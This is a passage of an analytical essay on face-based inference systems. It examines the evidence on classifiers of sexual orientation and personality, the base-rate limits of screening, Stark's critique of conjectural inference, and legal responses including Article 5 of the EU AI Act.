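Camera angle might explain the apparent differences in bone structure. A selfie taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women high, while gay men and lesbians hold it level. They infer this from the composites and did not measure it. They have evidence that VGG-Face responds to expression and head pose as well as anatomy. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used its output to tell happy from neutral expressions 92 per cent of the time, and to pick out every right-facing head in 576 images.

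Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming differs between gay and straight people, and point out that straight men and lesbians tended to wear baseball caps. But they also argue that the outline of the face alone gave over 70 per cent accuracy for men and over 60 per cent for women, and that a network built to recognise people should be unaffected by anything that changes from one picture to the next. White's results count against the second point, and the outline of a photographed face also changes with the camera angle. Kosinski and Wang's best reply is that the threat to privacy remains even if grooming explains everything, since people make many of these choices without thinking. They may be right, but this reply means giving up their claim about biology.

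Leuner repeated the work with 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from many countries. The thesis also added a test that reduced each photograph to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. The grid is too coarse to show a nose or a jaw, but it keeps the rough colour and brightness of the face and its surroundings.

| Ranking score (AUC, per cent) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, one photograph | 81 | 71 |
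| Leuner, one photograph | 68 | 77 |
| Leuner, three photographs | 78 | 88 |
| Leuner, positions of facial features only, one photograph | 62 | 72 |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares, one photograph | 63 | 72 |

The correlation appeared again, but in a different form. Women were now easier to classify than men, and the outline of the face, which had been among the best predictors in the original study, was among the worst. The two samples differed in several ways, so these changes do not rule out a biological cause, but they would be unexpected if both systems had found the same fixed difference in anatomy.

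The coloured squares did as well as the positions of the facial features. Leuner suggests several reasons, including make-up, lighting, different phones and the way each website compresses its images. The differences in compression are a serious problem for the whole replication. All the photographs of straight people came from one general dating site, while more than nine in ten of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from two sites for gay users only. The software may therefore have learned partly to tell websites apart.

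Some of the tests counted against the rival explanation. When Leuner balanced the sample so that half the men in each group had facial hair, the score for men hardly changed, and balancing for glasses also made little difference. Head angle correlated only weakly with orientation, at most 0.16, although the sample excluded pictures taken from steep angles. None of these cues alone can explain the result, but a combination of many cues still might.

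Leuner also tested the models on pairs of portraits of the three critics, who had changed their glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angle between pictures. Each model gave both pictures of a person the same label. This is weak evidence, because there were only six pictures, and a network built to recognise someone across photographs should be consistent whether or not its label is right. The thesis leaves the cause open, which seems right.

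### What a score says about one person

Suppose 5 per cent of a population has some trait, and a test correctly classifies 80 per cent of the people who have it and 80 per cent of those who don't. The 80 per cent is a share of people, unlike the ranking scores above. Among 1,000 people, 50 have the trait, and the test flags 40 of them. It also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 950, which is 190 people. So 40 of the 230 people it flags, or 17 per cent, have the trait.

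The general formula, where p is the base rate, a is the share of people with the trait whom the test gets right, and b is the share of people without it whom the test gets right, is:

P(trait | flagged) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − b))

In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) consider a population that is 4 per cent gay and a test that is right for 90 per cent of both gay and straight people. Only 27 per cent of the people it flagged as gay would be gay. Even a test that caught every gay person would need to be right about roughly 96 per cent of straight people before most of those it flagged were gay.

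The share of flagged men who are gay also depends on how many one chooses to flag. Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a system with their five-photograph score of 91 per cent. Of the 100 men this system rates most likely to be gay, 47 are gay, as are nine of the top ten. If the system worked as well outside the sample, it might be useful to a government that wanted to find some gay men and did not care how many it missed.

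The 17 per cent is low because the trait is rare. If half the population had the trait, the same test would be right about 80 per cent of the people it flagged. This arithmetic applies to mammograms and every other screening test for something uncommon, and it would apply even if scientists fully understood the biology. So although the figure seems at first to support Stark's point that a pattern in a population need not hold for an individual, it gives no reason to think that inferences about people are a special kind of guesswork.

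A person the classifier flags has a 17 per cent chance of having the trait, compared with 5 per cent for a person picked at random. Reporting the 17 per cent figure avoids the error Stark describes. Gelman and colleagues recommend adding a third category for people about whom the classifier is unsure, which would make the error harder to commit.

Medical screening is easier to check than face-reading. A doctor who sees something suspicious on a mammogram can order a biopsy. Someone who suspects from a photograph that a man is gay can only ask him or look for other signs. In a country that punishes homosexuality, the man has good reason to deny it, so the people who run the system might never learn how often it was wrong.

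All these calculations also assume that the people being judged resemble the people in the study. Gelman and colleagues object that the researchers treated signs of sexual orientation as a fixed property of faces, when they are partly communication. "Gaydar" first meant the ability of gay people to recognise one another by signals that outsiders might miss, and people on a dating site want others to know whom they hope to meet. Kosinski and Wang also tested the classifier on about 900 Facebook pictures and report similar accuracy. But Gelman and colleagues say that it did less well on them, and that the gay men in that sample had liked pages such as "I love being gay".

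The software might identify people who hide their orientation if the correlation comes from the shape of the skull, but it may fail for them if the correlation comes from grooming and self-presentation, because they have reason to avoid those signals. Both samples consisted of people who had made their orientation public, so we can't tell from the scores which is true. The warning about privacy is reasonable as a precaution, but the results don't show that a photograph exposes someone who is trying to hide their orientation.

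### Personality and the careers of graduates

After the study appeared, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report, Kosinski predicted that software would soon measure intelligence, political orientation and criminal inclinations from faces. A more recent study makes a similar claim about personality, and it is closer to the hiring software that worries Stark. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a working paper, analysed the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who had taken an MBA at one of the top 110 American business schools between 2000 and 2023. (LinkedIn is a networking site where people post their careers.)

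The software, built by another team, scores a face on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. That team trained it on photographs and personality questionnaires from volunteers, 12,447 at first and 128,453 for the current version. In the team's tests, the photo scores correlated with people's own answers at 0.14 to 0.36, so they accounted for 2 to 13 per cent of the variation. Guenzel and colleagues point out that ratings by coworkers aren't far more accurate, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.41.

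They then compared the fifth of graduates with the most "desirable" faces with the fifth with the least desirable. "Desirable" means whichever mix of the five scores went with the better outcome, so the mix changes with the outcome. Extraversion, for example, went with higher pay but a lower-ranked school. In their first job after the degree, people in the top group earned more than those in the bottom group, by 8.4 per cent among men and 11.8 per cent among women. When the researchers controlled for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph such as blur and smiling, the differences fell to 4.3 per cent for men and 4.7 per cent for women. For comparison, the pay gap between white and Black graduates was 3.5 per cent for men and 7.3 per cent for women. People in the top group also stayed longer in their first job, by 20 per cent for men and 37 per cent for women.

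Differences of this size would matter to an employer who screens thousands of applicants, but they give very little information about any one applicant. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of the variation in careers remains unexplained.

They also did not observe anyone's pay. Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, estimates pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study therefore shows that people with certain faces tend to get certain kinds of job, but it can't show that they earn more than others in the same job. Guenzel and colleagues give more attention to this sorting in the newer version of the paper (2026), where they report that people move into occupations that value their traits and earn more when their traits match what the occupation demands.

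Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim* mentions that the 2020 paper describing the face-reading software was one of about two dozen cited as "ML-laundered", a phrase implying that machine learning has made old pseudoscience respectable. The label alone doesn't show where the careers study might go wrong.

Recruiters and admissions officers also see faces. If they prefer people who look a certain way, a score taken from the face will predict careers even if it has nothing to do with personality. Controlling for race and attractiveness removes only some of this effect, because someone can look competent or reliable without being attractive. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that genes, hormones and other people's reactions could each link face to personality, but they leave it to others to find out how the link works. They also found that scores from LinkedIn pictures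 closely matched scores from student directory pictures taken about eight years earlier. This shows that the software scores the same face consistently, but it would also do so if it were measuring what recruiters like.

Researchers could test this by giving the graduates a personality questionnaire. If their answers accounted for the link between face and career, the software would probably be detecting personality. If the link remained after accounting for their answers, an employer who used the score might just be automating the preferences of earlier recruiters, as at the firm whose managers marked people down for their accents.

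Guenzel and colleagues do not recommend using the scores in hiring, and they call the practice statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". They think software could be adjusted to give equal results across races and sexes, but that this would not settle whether it is right to reject one white man instead of another because of his face. They also worry about the effect on people's incentives, since someone could become more conscientious through hard work without their face changing.

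## Using the argument to ban or restrict systems

Stark proposes that regulators begin by assessing a system's form of inference and the domain where it is used, whereas they usually ask how accurate it is and what harm it does. He gives no checklist, but his examples of inferences that fail this test are those about personality, criminality and emotional state. A policy built on it would ban a whole class of products now on sale. He also wants people to apply the test early enough to refuse some uses before anyone builds the systems.

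It is unclear how strict Stark means to be. He writes that the policy would ban these systems categorically, but in the next sentence he says they "deserve heightened legal, technical and social scrutiny", which suggests that regulators might still allow them.

### The earlier article on physiognomic AI

Stark takes this class of products from *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article he wrote with Jevan Hutson, a technology policy advocate trained in law. The article defines physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or rank a person's body composition, protected class status (such as race or sex), perceived character, capabilities and future social outcomes from physical or behavioural characteristics, including face, voice, gait and heart rate.

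The definition is deliberately broad because narrow ones leave gaps. In 2019, legislators in Washington State considered two bills on facial recognition. The bill that industry supported covered only software that identifies people, so it would not have applied to a company selling character scores. The other, which civil liberties groups supported, also covered software that analyses a face for mood, state of mind or dangerousness.

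But Stark and Hutson's definition of physiognomic AI is too broad. It covers software that measures body fat from a scan, because the software infers body composition from a physical characteristic, yet nobody would call that physiognomy. They also describe facial recognition as a subclass of physiognomic AI, but write in a footnote that the purpose of physiognomic AI is not to identify a specific individual. They expect critics to accuse them of lumping harmless technologies together with harmful ones, and reply that many common technologies rely on physiognomic principles without anyone noticing. That may be true of a photo filter that guesses a user's sex, but it does not justify including the body-fat software.

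Stark and Hutson propose four legal routes, starting with outright abolition. They argue that lawmakers should reject physiognomic AI as oppressive and unjust, and should not settle for consent forms, opt-outs or human review, because these safeguards shift the question from whether to use the technology to how to use it. They ask readers to imagine phrenologists with callipers working throughout public life, and point out that supervising each one would not solve the problem. There is precedent for a ban, as Georgia law lets counties prohibit phrenology for money, along with fortune-telling and palmistry.

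Consumer protection law offers another route. American federal law prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in trade, and every state has a similar statute. The Federal Trade Commission once considered morality when deciding what was unfair, but since 1980 it has mainly asked whether a practice causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. An agency would have to argue this separately for each product. Stark and Hutson therefore want legislatures to declare physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive per se, so that no official has to debate whether a particular face-reading system works.

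A third approach is to extend biometric privacy law. Illinois lets people sue private companies that misuse their biometric data, such as face scans, and bars companies from profiting from it. Stark and Hutson would add physiognomic AI to the list of forbidden practices. Finally, they would ban it in "public accommodations", the American civil rights term for places such as hotels, restaurants and stadiums. A 2020 Washington bill proposed this for "artificial intelligence-enabled profiling", and would also have banned such profiling in decisions about loans, housing and jobs. The other laws mostly concern businesses, so only outright abolition would clearly stop a police force that built its own software.

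Stark and Hutson expect three objections. The first is that better data will make the systems accurate. They reply that reliable judgements of character from outward features are "epistemologically impossible", and that collecting the data would require far more surveillance. The second is that a ban would stifle innovation. They answer that some innovation should be stifled, and that phrenology was also profitable. The third is that the software could correct human prejudice or help disabled people. They respond that phrenologists also believed they were making criminal justice fairer, and they dismiss assistive uses on the same ground.

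The last reply is weak because software that tells a blind person that a colleague looks amused has little in common with software that ranks job applicants, even if both use the same model. The reply about data assumes the point in dispute. The 2022 article calls physiognomy baseless and cites critics who agree, but barely explains why no amount of data could help. The 2023 article tries to explain this by distinguishing conjectural from empirical science. It also extends the criticism beyond systems that analyze faces or bodies, because a forecast made from someone's bank records can be conjectural too.

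### The right to reasonable inferences

Stark connects his test with a proposal by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two scholars of technology law and ethics at Oxford. Data protection law mostly concerns the data that people hand over, but the damage often comes from what a company infers from them. Wachter and Mittelstadt want the law to protect data according to their use and impact, and to make companies justify high-risk inferences in advance. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) proposes that a company should have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could also challenge an inference afterwards.

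Stark offers his distinction as a way to judge these justifications. Suppose a firm reports that its interview software agrees with trained raters 90 per cent of the time. An official applying the distinction would ask what the raters could see that justified calling an applicant honest, instead of accepting the figure alone as proof of reliability.

This is probably the most practical use of the argument, but it fits poorly with Stark and Hutson's 2022 article. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a procedure in which a company can win, while Stark and Hutson reject procedures for physiognomic AI because they make it look legitimate. Stark could combine the two positions by banning some inferences outright and requiring justification for the rest. He would then need a way to sort inferences into these two groups, which is how he intends his test to be used.

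### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, prohibits eight practices, three of which overlap with Stark's list. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but describes enforcement as highly fragmented. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how officials should interpret the prohibitions. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

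| Practice | What the Act bans | Main exception | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime | People should be judged on what they actually do |
| Emotion inference | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons | Doubtful science, discrimination, intrusion, unequal power |
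| Biometric categorisation | Inferring a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, including in law enforcement | Dignity, privacy, discrimination |

The reasons for the ban on inferring emotions come closest to Stark's. In the preamble to the Act, lawmakers wrote of "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures, across situations and even within one person. They listed limited reliability and limited generalisability among the main faults. Their criticism resembles Stark's complaint that a pattern in a population need not hold for an individual. The Commission, like Stark and Hutson, refers to a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues,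 who concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl.

However, doubts about the science cannot explain the ban's limits. The European Commission gives the example of a call centre that uses voice analysis to detect anger. The centre may not use the software on its employees, but Article 5 does not stop it from using the same software on its customers. If anger is hard to detect from a voice, it is equally hard in both cases. The difference is that an employer has power over employees, and the preamble gives this as a reason for limiting the ban to work and education. The Commission also applies the ban to job applicants, because they are in a similarly weak position.

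Other limits of the ban also have little to do with Stark's forms of inference. Software may record that a newsreader is smiling, but at work it may not infer that she is happy, which fits his distinction between a visible sign and a hidden state. But the ban does not cover software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of her emails, because text is not biometric data, although this inference is at least as conjectural. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) welcomes the ban and notes that it was missing from the original proposal of 2021. Two European data protection bodies had asked that year for a much wider ban, with exceptions only for cases such as health.

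The rule on crime prediction depends even more on how people use the software. Police may not predict terrorism from someone's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone. Yet in another of the European Commission's examples, a judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial may consult a risk tool trained on criminal histories, age group, social behaviour, income and employment. Both tools infer future conduct from group patterns. The second use is lawful because the person is already accused and a judge is weighing facts about the case. Police may also forecast burglaries by district, because that does not single out an individual.

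Lawmakers reasoned in nearly the opposite way to Stark about biometric categorisation. The Commission starts from the premise that people can extract sensitive information from biometric data, even without the subject's knowledge. It warns that someone could learn a person's beliefs or sexual orientation and treat them badly. The ban therefore applies to a classifier like Wang and Kosinski's whether or not it works.

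Article 5 falls well short of what Stark wants in two respects. Its list of traits that companies may not infer from biometric data omits personality, and personality is not an emotion, so a recruiter who scores applicants' conscientiousness from their photographs might escape all three bans. A separate ban on social scoring could apply if the resulting treatment were unjustified or disproportionate. The Act also largely exempts research and development, whereas Stark wants to stop some systems before anyone develops them.

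### Three systems under Stark's test

Emotion scoring in job interviews is the easy case for Stark. The software infers a hidden state from a visible sign, such as a frown, and then often guesses how the applicant will behave at work. Stark would ban it because the inference is conjectural and the domain is on his list. European law also bans it when the score uses biometric data. Companies have also retreated on their own. HireVue, an American firm that sells video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it would stop analysing faces, though Stark and Hutson note that it continued to analyse intonation and behaviour.

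Software that looks for tumours in medical images makes the same kind of inference, from a shadow on a scan to a disease that nobody has yet observed. Ginzburg grouped medicine with physiognomy for this reason. Stark writes that even tightly bounded tasks, such as finding abnormalities in medical images, "struggle at scale", and that conjecture runs through the diagnosis of physical disease. But he does not propose a ban. The difficulty he mentions is performance, and clinical trials can show whether a particular system has overcome it. A regulator who considered only the form of inference would have to treat the tumour detector and the emotion scorer alike.

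Stark's domain test separates the tumour detector from the emotion scorer, since he describes the diagnosis of physical disease as one of the parts of medicine most open to causal explanation. The distinction is sensible, but it works because a biopsy can check the tumour detector's results and there is no comparable check for the emotion scorer. Even if an applicant admitted she was nervous, that would be little evidence of how she would do the job.

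Forecasting life outcomes from records is harder to classify. An agency might want to predict which families will lose their homes or which children will do badly at school. A program trained on past families makes an ordinary inductive forecast without inferring a hidden character, so in form it is the least abductive of the three. Anyone can check the forecast by waiting to see what happens. Stark's complaint about turning a contingent past into a necessary future applies only if the user ignores the forecast's uncertainty.

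The evidence against such forecasts comes from testing them. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. They had thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had not seen. The best models accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and hardship and about 5 per cent in the other outcomes, only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

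Later work suggests that the result depends on what researchers try to predict. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on Danish records of work, income and health. The model was more accurate than the methods they compared it with at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues returned to the American study and interviewed 40 of the families. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

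That conclusion supports Stark's scepticism about forecasting people's lives. Stark and Hutson quote the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who called predictions of job performance, reoffending and similar outcomes "fundamentally dubious". But forecasts of death and eviction use the same form of inference, so that form cannot explain why one forecast does better than the other. A weak forecast also does not always justify a ban. A housing charity that uses one to decide whom to call first may do some good and little harm, while a landlord who uses it to refuse tenants could help cause the evictions it predicts.

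Sorting the three systems by form of inference therefore groups them wrongly, because it puts the tumour detector with the emotion scorer and the life forecast in a class of its own. Stark gets more plausible answers by looking at the domain, but "domain" covers several questions: whether anyone can check the result, how well the system has done in tests, and who is harmed by a mistake. A regulator could ask these questions directly, without first deciding whether an inference is abductive.

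### Grounds that do not depend on the form of inference

In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Gentzel argues against facial profiling by governments on grounds of equality before the law. The main example is Faception, an Israeli company that offers to identify terrorists, paedophiles and potential murderers from their faces. Its chief technology officer says the software flagged nine of the 11 terrorists in a Paris attack, but that figure means little without the number of innocent people it would also have flagged.

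Gentzel argues that government use of facial profiling could be incompatible with classical liberalism, which requires governments to treat people equally before the law. Unjustified discrimination by a government violates that requirement, and profiling could lead to such discrimination. Most of the dispute concerns this last claim, which Gentzel defends by comparing two imagined societies. In one, the police watch people from childhood because software classifies their faces as those of murderers. In the other, they do so because of people's race. Most readers will find the second society outrageous even if the statistics are correct. Gentzel argues that the first is no better, because a face does not cause murder any more than race does. Both policies therefore treat people differently without a morally relevant reason.

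Gentzel finds that the company offers very thin evidence for one possible defense of the software, that faces reflect genes and genes influence crime. The company relies partly on research with mice and on the Chinese tradition of face-reading. The one human study behind its claim about genes and personality examined the well-being of 837 pairs of twins, not their crimes. Gentzel also has an objection that would hold even if the evidence were better. It draws on the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that someone with power over them treats them as having lower moral worth. A state that registers innocent people as likely murderers demeans them even if the register is somewhat accurate.

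The appeal to Hellman is more convincing than the appeal to causes. A fever does not cause an infection, yet doctors rightly treat feverish patients differently, so acting on a sign that is not a cause is not always unjust. The appeal to Hellman avoids this problem, because a doctor who takes a patient's temperature to help her does not lower her standing. Gentzel's conclusion is also more cautious than Stark's. The argument establishes a serious risk but does not show that facial profiling is always immoral, and Gentzel proposes safeguards for governments that use it.

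An objection based on discrimination can also apply to people who use no software. *Differences that make a difference* argues that the ethical problems of computer profiling come from statistical discrimination in general, not from the algorithm. A manager who rejects applicants because they look lazy makes the same kind of judgement as a face-reading program, and a ban on automated conjecture would not stop him. Automation still matters because one vendor's program can lead hundreds of employers to reject the same person.

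Some objections to facial recognition become stronger as the technology improves. Selinger and Leong (2021), in *The Ethics of Facial Recognition Technology*, include the harms of "perfect facial surveillance" among the main ethical issues. A government that could reliably detect dissent in faces would be more dangerous than one that only thought it could. Stark's argument would not apply to that government, because it condemns the inference as unreliable. If lawmakers based a ban entirely on that argument, they would have to reconsider the ban whenever a company produced a good test result, whereas a ban based on privacy or unequal power could remain in place.
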